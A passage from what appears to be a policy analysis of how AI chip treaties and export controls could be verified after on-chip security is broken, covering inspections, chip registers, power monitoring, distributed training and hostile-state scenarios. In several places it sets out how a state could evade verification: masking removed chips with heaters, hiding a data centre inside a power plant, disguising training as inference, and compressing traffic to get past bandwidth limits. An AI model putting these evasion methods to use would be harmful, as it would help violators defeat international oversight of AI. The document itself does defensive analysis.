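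Power meters could provide some of the warnings. At an assumed $50,000 each, including installation and seals, one meter at each of the 100 sites would cost $5 million in total. Meters also work between visits without taking servers out of use. But they measure electricity rather than chips, so normal changes in demand could easily hide the removal of 1% of a site's chips.

An owner could also hide a larger removal by using the same amount of power for something else. Removing 1,000 chips would cut a site's demand by about one megawatt, which 500 two-kilowatt heaters could replace. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, running the heaters all year would cost about $700,000, far less than the $30 million the chips are worth. A steady power reading is therefore weak evidence that the chips are still there, but an unexplained drop is a good reason to send a team.

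## How long the fallback holds

Inspections, registers and power monitoring have to replace the broken hardware controls until enough of the chip stock is either new and secure or fitted with secure add-on devices. That period starts at the break itself, so it includes any months before the verifier discovers it. These measures become less effective over time, mainly because developers keep learning to do the same work with fewer chips.

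### Repair times

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that chips with better security were at least two years away. Part of that time would be spent testing the chips and convincing rival states that the design had no backdoor. The new chips would then need more than another year to make up a large share of the world's stock, so the whole process would take over three years.

An add-on device could be quicker. A small secure processor would sit beside the existing AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The processor would be easier to design and produce than an AI chip because it can be much simpler and slower. Scher and Thiergart expected development to take one to two years, and production and fitting another year, for a total of two to three years. However, technicians would need physical access to each chip to fit the device, so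 hidden chips would never get one.

A late discovery delays either repair. If the owner conceals the break for six months, the add-on arrives two and a half to three and a half years after the break. Preparation shortens the wait, and Scher and Thiergart list the add-on among the mechanisms whose development should start early. If a tested design were ready, and did not have the same flaw as the broken chips, producing and fitting the add-on would still take a year.

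How much of the stock must be secure depends on the verifier's purpose. Suppose the stock doubles every year and all the new chips are secure. After three years, seven-eighths of the stock is secure, which may satisfy an export regulator. But if 20 million chips were insecure at the time of the break, most of them still exist, and 10,000 of them in an undeclared building are as useful to a treaty violator as before. For a treaty body, the period ends only when inspectors have fitted, sealed or scrapped nearly all the old chips.

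### How fast the required site shrinks

Suppose that training a model with some forbidden capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents 100 days. If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, the same job fits in 10,000 after

ln 10 ÷ ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At g = 3, this is 2.1 years. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts, roughly the smallest that satellite searches have reliably found. After another 2.1 years, 1,000 would be enough, and the site's cooling would look like a hospital's.

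As this happens, sites the verifier could once ignore become large enough for a violation, although hidden sites do not become harder to see.

With 10,000 chips and g = 3, a patient operator could start after one year, train for 333 days and finish about 1.9 years from now. If it waited the full 2.1 years, until the job took only 100 days, it would finish about 2.4 years from now.

Published estimates of g differ widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several, including threefold a year from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues and sixfold from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The article's own best guess, from February 2026, is tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecasts about twentyfold over the following year. The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence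 Explosion* (2026), works out at about 2.5. It pools four earlier figures and gives half the weight to the efficiency of running models rather than training them.

| Estimate | g, with range | Years from 100,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 (1.5 to 64) | 2.1 (0.6 to 5.7) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (2 to 50) | 1.3 (0.6 to 3.3) |
| MIRI | 20 (2 to 200) | 0.8 (0.4 to 3.3) |
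| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.0 (0.6 to 3.3) |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 2.5 (1.1 to 5.5) |

The ranges are wide because developers often don't publish how much computation they used, and because benchmarks soon become too easy to show a long trend. The ranges also come from different methods and confidence levels, so the table can't show which estimate is best.

### Which estimate fits a hidden project

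MIRI's figure is high partly because it measures how quickly later models catch up to capabilities that earlier models already reached. For each capability level, its analysis follows the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before them. The computation needed falls sixteenfold per year in the median trend and sixtyfold in a weighted average. A commenter on the full post at the forum LessWrong objected that a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drive the result. If the first model to reach a level used far more computation than it needed, the later fall looks steeper.

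Still, many violators would be catching up. A hidden project that wants a capability others already have can train its model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using 3% of its training computation. Distillation can't take a project beyond the stronger model's capabilities, so a slower estimate fits better if the treaty forbids a capability that no model has yet.

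The most skilled developers may also be far ahead of the average. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared across the industry cut the computation needed for a given test score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But among major developers, the computation needed for one modest score fell 50-fold over the period, and with smaller developers included it fell nearly 8,000-fold. A verifier that plans for the average could therefore greatly overestimate how much computation the most skilled developers need.

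There is also evidence that g could be much lower under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that two changes in how developers build and train models may account for most of the measured progress up to 2023, and that both help more as training runs grow. If a treaty stopped runs from growing, some of this progress would stop too. Tadepalli reports that gains that did not depend on scale totaled only about 2.6-fold over 11 years. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take about 26 years. A verifier should not rely on such a slow rate, because Gundlach and colleagues ran only very small experiments and did not count improvements made after a model's initial training.

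The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research partly to slow this decline. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some restrictions like these to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. The restrictions would be harder to enforce if AI systems did most of the research. In Tadepalli's model, automated AI research can make progress accelerate even with a fixed number of chips. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations, a share that Tadepalli warns is not a probability. If it accelerated in reality, g would rise every year and the formula would overestimate the time.

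### Better chips and larger starting points

More efficient chips reduce a site's power demand further. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months and the record power capacity every ten, which implies that computing capacity per megawatt rises about 1.4-fold a year. At g = 3, a job that needs 100 megawatts today would need 10 after 1.6 years instead of 2.1. This helps a violator only if it can get new chips, because chips it hid before the break benefit only from better algorithms.

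The number of chips a job needs today matters as much as the rate at which that number falls. Huawei's Horinger site has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which implies that Colossus 2 has more than a million H100-equivalents. A job that needs a million H100-equivalents today would fit on 10,000 after 4.2 years at g = 3, or after two years at g = 10.

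Scher and colleagues' draft treaty starts much lower, with a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 290 of them could complete a run of that size in 100 days. Satellite searches could not enforce this limit even on the day the treaty began.

### Training across several sites

The calculation so far assumes that all the chips are in one building. If ten sites of 10,000 chips can train a model together, a violator with 100,000 chips does not need to build one large site or wait for better algorithms.

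With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, instead of exchanging results at every step. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, split training among eight groups of chips at Google. The results matched those of ordinary training for models of up to nine billion parameters, with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The groups could use different generations of chips, and when one group failed, the others kept working. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related test that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

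These models are small compared with the largest ones, and spreading the work across sites can slow training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that, in earlier tests, going from one site to eight was like losing a third of the computation. If that trend continued, a 100-day job would take about 160 days across ten sites and 250 days across 100 sites. A state might accept either delay to avoid detection.

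Volunteers and small companies are much further from training frontier models this way. By December 2025, their largest runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading models. These runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. The main obstacle is gathering enough chips, which a state with a large hidden stock has already done.

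Distributed training also makes any bandwidth limits that inspectors might impose between pods less effective. In the earlier example, a connection of one gigabyte a second made it impractical for pods to train a trillion-parameter model together. If the pods exchanged results only every 500 steps and compressed each parameter to four bits, they would need to send an average of one gigabyte per step, which the connection could carry if each step took a second. Developers have used both techniques, but Epoch AI cautions that many such methods remain untested in combination or at large scale.

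The verifier could lower the limit to ten megabytes a second, which would still be enough for the pod to answer users. Loading a new trillion-parameter model would then take more than two days. Barnett suggests that internet providers could also look for suspicious transfers between sites, though a competent violator might disguise them.

Hiding chips at more sites gives the verifier more chances to find a site. If each of ten sites had an independent 20% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 89%. But sites that one agency built to the same plan might all escape notice. The chip balance is more dependable here, because 100,000 hidden chips would be missing from the register whether they were in one building or ten.

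### Chips from new suppliers

Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, all in Huawei chips, which is close to the amount the main calculation starts with. Withholding Nvidia chips would therefore not stop a Chinese project of this size.

Huawei's chips are less efficient than H100s, which gives the verifier some extra time. At Horinger's figure of 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 210 megawatts. At g = 3, it would be 2.8 years before the job could fit within 10 megawatts, about eight months longer than with H100s. This advantage will shrink if Huawei's chips become more efficient.

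### What lasts longer

Control of new chips should remain effective longer than the search for hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced AI chips, and think governments could probably prevent secret production for years. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to become more feasible as violations need less computing power, but a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

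Inspectors can also keep checking known chips, since a serial number or seal works the same way at a site of any size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this task does not fundamentally depend on how much computation a violation needs, though it becomes more expensive. At g = 3, the smallest number of missing chips that matters falls from 10,000 to 1,000 in 2.1 years. At a large site, detecting a loss of 1,000 chips takes about ten times as many random checks as detecting a loss of 10,000, so the inspectors' work roughly triples every year.

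The register also remains reliable, except for chips that may have moved during a gap in monitoring.

### Whether the fallback outlasts the repair

The search for hidden sites stays effective until the repair is complete only if g is low enough. The table shows the highest g at which a forbidden job would still need at least 10,000 H100-equivalents at that point.

| Time from break to repair | Job needs 100,000 at the break | Job needs 1 million at the break |
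|---|---|---|
| 2 years: fastest add-on, immediate discovery | 3.2 | 10 |
| 3 years: slowest add-on, immediate discovery | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 3.5 years: slowest add-on, discovery after six months | 1.9 | 3.7 |

If the job needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, the search works long enough for only the fastest repair to be ready at Tadepalli's estimate of g = 2.5. At Epoch AI's best guess of g = 10, it fails after one year, before any repair is ready. If the job needs a million, the search lasts until all three repairs are ready at g = 2.5, but barely until the fastest is ready at g = 10. New secure chips would take more than three years, so they do no better than the slowest add-on. These results all assume that the violator uses a single site.

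The required computation also begins to fall before the break. Suppose a treaty starts when the forbidden job needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, and someone breaks the chips a year later. By then, at g = 3, the job needs only 33,000, and the verifier has 1.1 years left instead of 2.1.

A verifier can improve its position by having an add-on design ready and by searching for hidden sites as soon as the treaty begins. If it also keeps every new chip under observation, the owners of any small sites it missed can benefit only from better algorithms.

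An export regulator has more time if its aim is to keep a rival behind the leading developers. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences among the leading models to training computation. A smuggler with 10,000 chips may be able to reproduce an older model while falling further behind the newest ones. But if the regulator wants to deny the rival a particular military capability, the decline in the computation needed to reach that capability matters as much as it does for a treaty.

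Barnett classifies a failure of chip monitoring as reversible, but considers algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove that a state has deleted every copy. If a state trained a forbidden model before the controls were repaired, they would also have to prevent inference, which may need only a few chips.

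## Whether physical access can replace chip-level control

After a break, the owner can forge what a chip reports, but the chip is still a physical object in a building that inspectors can visit. The argument that physical access can replace chip-level control has six premises:

1. Inspectors can find the chips that the verifier already knew about.
2. The companies and governments that host the chips will let inspectors in.
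3. Inspectors will notice if chips go missing.
4. They will recognise forbidden work on the chips that remain.
5. The chips that the verifier does not know about are too few to matter.
6. Regulators or other states can respond before a violation does its harm.

A violator needs only one of these to be false. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so that route determines how well the whole system works. If inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing missing chips but only a 30% chance of finding an undeclared site, a state that can either remove chips or build an undeclared site will build the site.

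### What four groups of researchers concluded

Scher and Thiergart are the most optimistic about physical access, which they think can often substitute for missing technology. They assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evasion, and they want verification to make a forbidden training run take, for example, more than 100 times as long. But they also assume that the major powers want an agreement about as strongly as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so their conclusion is mostly about what inspectors could achieve once a state had let them in.

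In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues find that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, even assuming that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss. However, some of these agreements, such as pooling resources for a shared project, are much easier to verify than rules about what data centres compute. They rate verification of those rules as impossible today and possible after five years of serious effort, including installing simple verification devices in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides trust. A treaty body that had not done this work before the chips' governance was broken would have to start it afterwards.

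In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that reasonable assurance would probably require "some combination" of methods, including cameras, inspectors and on-chip mechanisms. The wording leaves open whether a combination without on-chip mechanisms could be enough. In their commentary, they expect that until secure chips exist, inspectors would have to monitor the chips on site continuously or the owners would have to switch them off. If the chips' security were broken, their treaty would therefore return to this most intrusive form, but it would not necessarily end.

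Koopmanschap and Barten expect a verifier to keep control of known and new chips, and consider hidden chips the weak point. If nobody can find hidden sites, they write, the verifier monitors "only the compute that actors choose to show". Even for known chips, the set of measures they consider sufficient includes on-chip mechanisms. They leave open whether off-chip devices could cover every chip that lacks such mechanisms, and fall back on a complete shutdown if nothing else works. Of the eight treaty proposals they surveyed, seven include on-site inspectors and four include on-chip verification.

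The four works are not independent, because Aaron Scher is an author of three and Koopmanschap and Barten take much of their scheme from his draft treaty. The four conclusions are compatible because they mostly address different questions. Physical access is a good substitute for location reports from declared chips, a weaker substitute for reports on what those chips are doing, and little help in finding undeclared sites.

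### Known chips, missing chips and forbidden work

Scher and Thiergart warn that a lost or stolen AI chip is hard to find because it looks like any other computer from a distance. Inspectors may therefore never recover a diverted chip, but they can still show that it is missing.

Inspectors need continuous monitoring to catch an owner who returns chips only for inspections. Nuclear inspectors already do this on a large scale. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals worldwide, according to Scher and colleagues. But it can keep this equipment in a country only as long as that country accepts it. Iran, for example, removed the agency's cameras.

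Recognising forbidden work is harder. Scher and Thiergart expected that a state could evade many simple measurements by, for example, running training 20% slower to make it look like inference. Later experiments detected most disguised training, but mainly on single chips or in simulations. Re-running the declared work would be more convincing, but by then a government might guard the code as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

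Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the bandwidth between small groups of chips. However, a limit strict enough to prevent training might leave only enough bandwidth for text, which would block legitimate work with images and video.

A bandwidth limit also does not prevent dangerous inference. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to detect the training of a new model than to detect an existing one doing forbidden work, such as research towards a more powerful model. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but that is no longer a safe assumption. If a treaty has to restrict inference as well, the verifier needs to know what the models are being asked to do, which counting chips or measuring their power will not reveal.

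### Whether a state will let inspectors in

A working licence check limits a chip even if its owner stops cooperating. Each inspection requires cooperation, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that permission may have to come from the country under suspicion.

A government that broke its chips' controls to train a forbidden model would have reason to refuse inspectors physical access. But an honest government might also refuse, to protect military secrets or to avoid showing a rival where its data centres are vulnerable. A refusal is weaker evidence of cheating if honest governments often refuse too.

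Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheating state would refuse inspectors 90% of the time and an honest one 30% of the time. A refusal would then raise the chance of cheating to 25%. If both sides had already agreed on rules to protect military secrets, honest states might refuse only 5% of the time, and the same refusal would raise the chance to 67%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the terms of access need to be settled before chip-level controls are broken. Treating refusal as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, is much fairer if honest states have little reason to refuse.

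Governments are most likely to consent to inspections when neither can verify what the other is doing. Suppose someone publishes a way to break a chip that both the United States and China use. Each government can now forge its reports, and each knows that the other can too. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips even without such a break. A government that fears a secret project abroad may accept foreign inspectors at home in exchange for sending its own. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar exchange when they let each other's inspectors live beside their missile plants.

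A break that affects only one side's chips gives the two governments different incentives. If only Chinese-made chips are broken, China can forge its own reports while still receiving truthful ones from American chips. The United States would want to send inspectors to China, but China would learn little from sending its own in return. The United States could threaten to stop its own reporting until China admitted inspectors, but then neither side would have reliable reports during the dispute. A better treaty would state in advance that a break on either side starts inspections in both countries.

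If a state secretly breaks the governance mechanisms on its chips, nobody else knows there is a reason to ask for more access. Routine inspections therefore have to continue even while those mechanisms appear to work.

Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, the parties accept continuous verification of declared sites from the start, so verification there would not require new permission if chip-level controls were broken. A challenge inspection of an undeclared site, however, needs the agreement of every member of the treaty's Executive Council. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself.

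Even an approved challenge inspection has limits. The suspected state has 24 hours to grant access, though officials from another party may watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. The inspectors need the suspected state's approval, and that state does not have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. A chip treaty could copy this rule only if its council had more than two members.

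Military data centres are particularly difficult because the draft would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and admit foreign inspectors less often. This would make the treaty easier to accept while the chips were secure, but after a break the verifier would have the least information about the sites of greatest concern. The parties could agree beforehand that inspectors would then monitor the exits of those sites, as they did at the missile plants.

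The draft also gives states a commercial reason to cooperate. If the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance that a site is following the rules, the owner must switch off its chips. A state that wants to keep using them therefore has to offer better access. Inspectors would normally confirm that the chips were off, so a state that refused all access could ignore this rule too. However, satellites may show whether a large site's cooling equipment is still running.

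### When the verifier is also the supplier

An export regulator can make inspections a condition of sale without offering access to its own country's data centres.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and that countries without certification be unable to import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that chip suppliers are well placed to enforce this because there are so few of them. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each of the goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports.

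However, the threat of losing chip supplies is much less effective against China, which can buy from Huawei. Making inspections a condition of sale also gives a rival state no information about the supplier's own data centres, so it does not reduce the fear that might lead the rival to accept mutual inspections. Such conditions therefore suit third countries better, while rivals would probably need a reciprocal treaty.

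The two approaches can work together. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, states outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips from its members, which gives smaller countries a reason to join and accept inspections. Belfield expects that building institutions of this kind may take years or decades.

### Hidden chips and the time left to respond

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely mainly on searches for secret data centres, which they expect to be too easy to hide. This tracking would not cover any older chips already at undeclared sites.

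The number of hidden chips that can be tolerated depends on what they could do before anyone reacts. The table below shows Scher and colleagues' estimates for a training run of 10^24 operations, the limit in their draft treaty, along with the same estimates scaled up for a run 100 times larger. The estimates assume that each H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. This is optimistic, so real runs would probably take longer.

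| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |

The draft treaty's procedures are fast by diplomatic standards, but a forbidden run could finish before a state has to respond to a complaint. The state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, while 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents could complete the run in about 28 hours.

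This objection is less damaging than it looks because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low. In 2025 they expected models trained with 10^24 operations not to be dangerous, and DeepSeek had already used about three times as much to train V3. A run slightly above the limit would therefore probably not be a disaster. A run of 10^26 operations would take 10,000 chips almost four months, which leaves time to act if somebody notices early. Better algorithms reduce this margin every year.

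Acting in time also requires willing governments. The draft treaty would allow sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such threats may fail, citing North Korea. The IAEA asked for a special inspection there in 1993, after intelligence pointed to undeclared plutonium, and North Korea refused. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, 13 years after the IAEA's request. Sanctions did not make it give up its programme.

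### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own if fully developed. One uses security features in the chip. Two use external devices, namely network taps and analogue sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

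The table compares what would remain of each layer after a break if the state still admitted inspectors, and if it expelled them.

| Layer | After a break, with access | After a break, without access |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Lost | Lost |
| Network taps | Usable if they do not depend on the chips' keys | Lost |
| Analogue sensors | Usable, with a margin of error | Lost |
| Whistleblower programmes | Usable | Weaker, because reporting is riskier |
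| Interviews | Usable | Mostly lost, except with people who have left the country |
| National intelligence | Usable | Usable |

Five layers would survive the break, but they are not equally ready. Baker and colleagues expect states could probably evade the taps and sensors until researchers improve them substantially. The strongest taps would also need redesigned hardware next to the chips, and the sensors would probably need a trusted group of computers to analyse their results. The three layers that depend on people could start with little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work.

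Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, and the assurance they give together depends heavily on that independence. Suppose three methods each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one detects it is 87.5%. If they always fail at the same time, the second and third methods add nothing, and the chance of detection stays at 50%.

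Most real combinations will be somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one trick defeats all three methods, and that otherwise they work independently. Each method must catch 62.5% of violations where the trick fails to detect half of all violations. The chance that at least one of the three detects a violation is 76%.

Independence also affects false alarms. If each method flags 5% of honest sites and any one alarm starts an investigation, using three independent methods will lead to investigations of about 14% of honest sites. A verifier could require two alarms before investigating, but it would then miss more violations.

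A state could defeat several verification methods at once by putting a data centre inside a power plant. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists this as a way to evade energy monitoring. It could also make the data centre harder to detect by thermal satellite, because a power plant already gives off a lot of heat. Expelling inspectors would do much more damage. It would remove the taps, the sensors and most interviews on the same day, because these layers all depend on the state's permission even though they use different technologies.

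### A cooperative country with 20 sites

In this invented case, a country has 20 declared sites with 10,000 H100s each and imports all its chips. A hacker publishes a way to forge the chips' reports, and within a week the government invites inspectors in.

Five teams, each finishing one site a week, can check samples at all 20 sites in four weeks. They have a good chance of noticing if 1% of the chips at any site are missing. The teams also install cameras and start limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, which takes several months. Until that work is finished, inspectors stay at the largest sites, and the owners switch off any group of chips whose work they cannot explain.

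The government also helps search for hidden chips. Manufacturers' records show that 203,000 H100s entered the country, 3,000 more than its companies have declared. Police and tax officials establish that owners scrapped or legally resold 2,500 of those 3,000, but they cannot trace the other 500.

This would be a good result for an export regulator. The regulator would have replaced most of what the location checks provided, and 500 chips are too few to change the balance between countries. It would still have to find out who is using the other chips remotely, but location checks would not have revealed that either.

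Whether physical access gives a treaty body enough assurance depends on the treaty's compute limit. At the rate assumed in the earlier table, 500 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 23 days, so physical access is not enough to enforce a limit of that size. A run of 10^26 operations would take them more than six years, which would give the police time to keep searching.

### A hostile state that ends access

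Suppose a hostile state has the same 20 sites and 200,000 chips. On the day it breaks the chips' controls, it expels the inspectors and disconnects their cameras.

The last inventory is accurate that morning but becomes less reliable every day. Satellites can show that the sites are still running, but not whether lorries have removed 5,000 chips or what the remaining chips are doing. The state now has little need for hidden sites, because it can use the chips it had already declared. If all 200,000 could work together at the rate in the earlier table, they would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six days and one of 10^27 in about two months. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice before a state withdraws, but this state has ignored that requirement.

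Expelling inspectors at least gives the other governments a clear warning. It is easier to interpret than a few missing serial numbers, and they don't have to wait for laboratory results or a second inspection. They can stop chip deliveries the same day, but this does not affect the 200,000 chips already in the country.

Working licences would have limited the damage, which physical access cannot do once the state has expelled the inspectors. If each licence covered a month of computation, the chips would have stopped within about 30 days of the expulsion. By then they could have performed about 5 × 10^26 operations, enough to finish the smaller run but only half of the larger one.

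The nearest physical substitute is to keep some of the chips abroad. Scher and colleagues mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. If 150,000 of the 200,000 chips were abroad, the run of 10^27 operations would take about eight months instead of two. The state would have to agree to this before the break, and a state already planning to cheat would have good reason to refuse.
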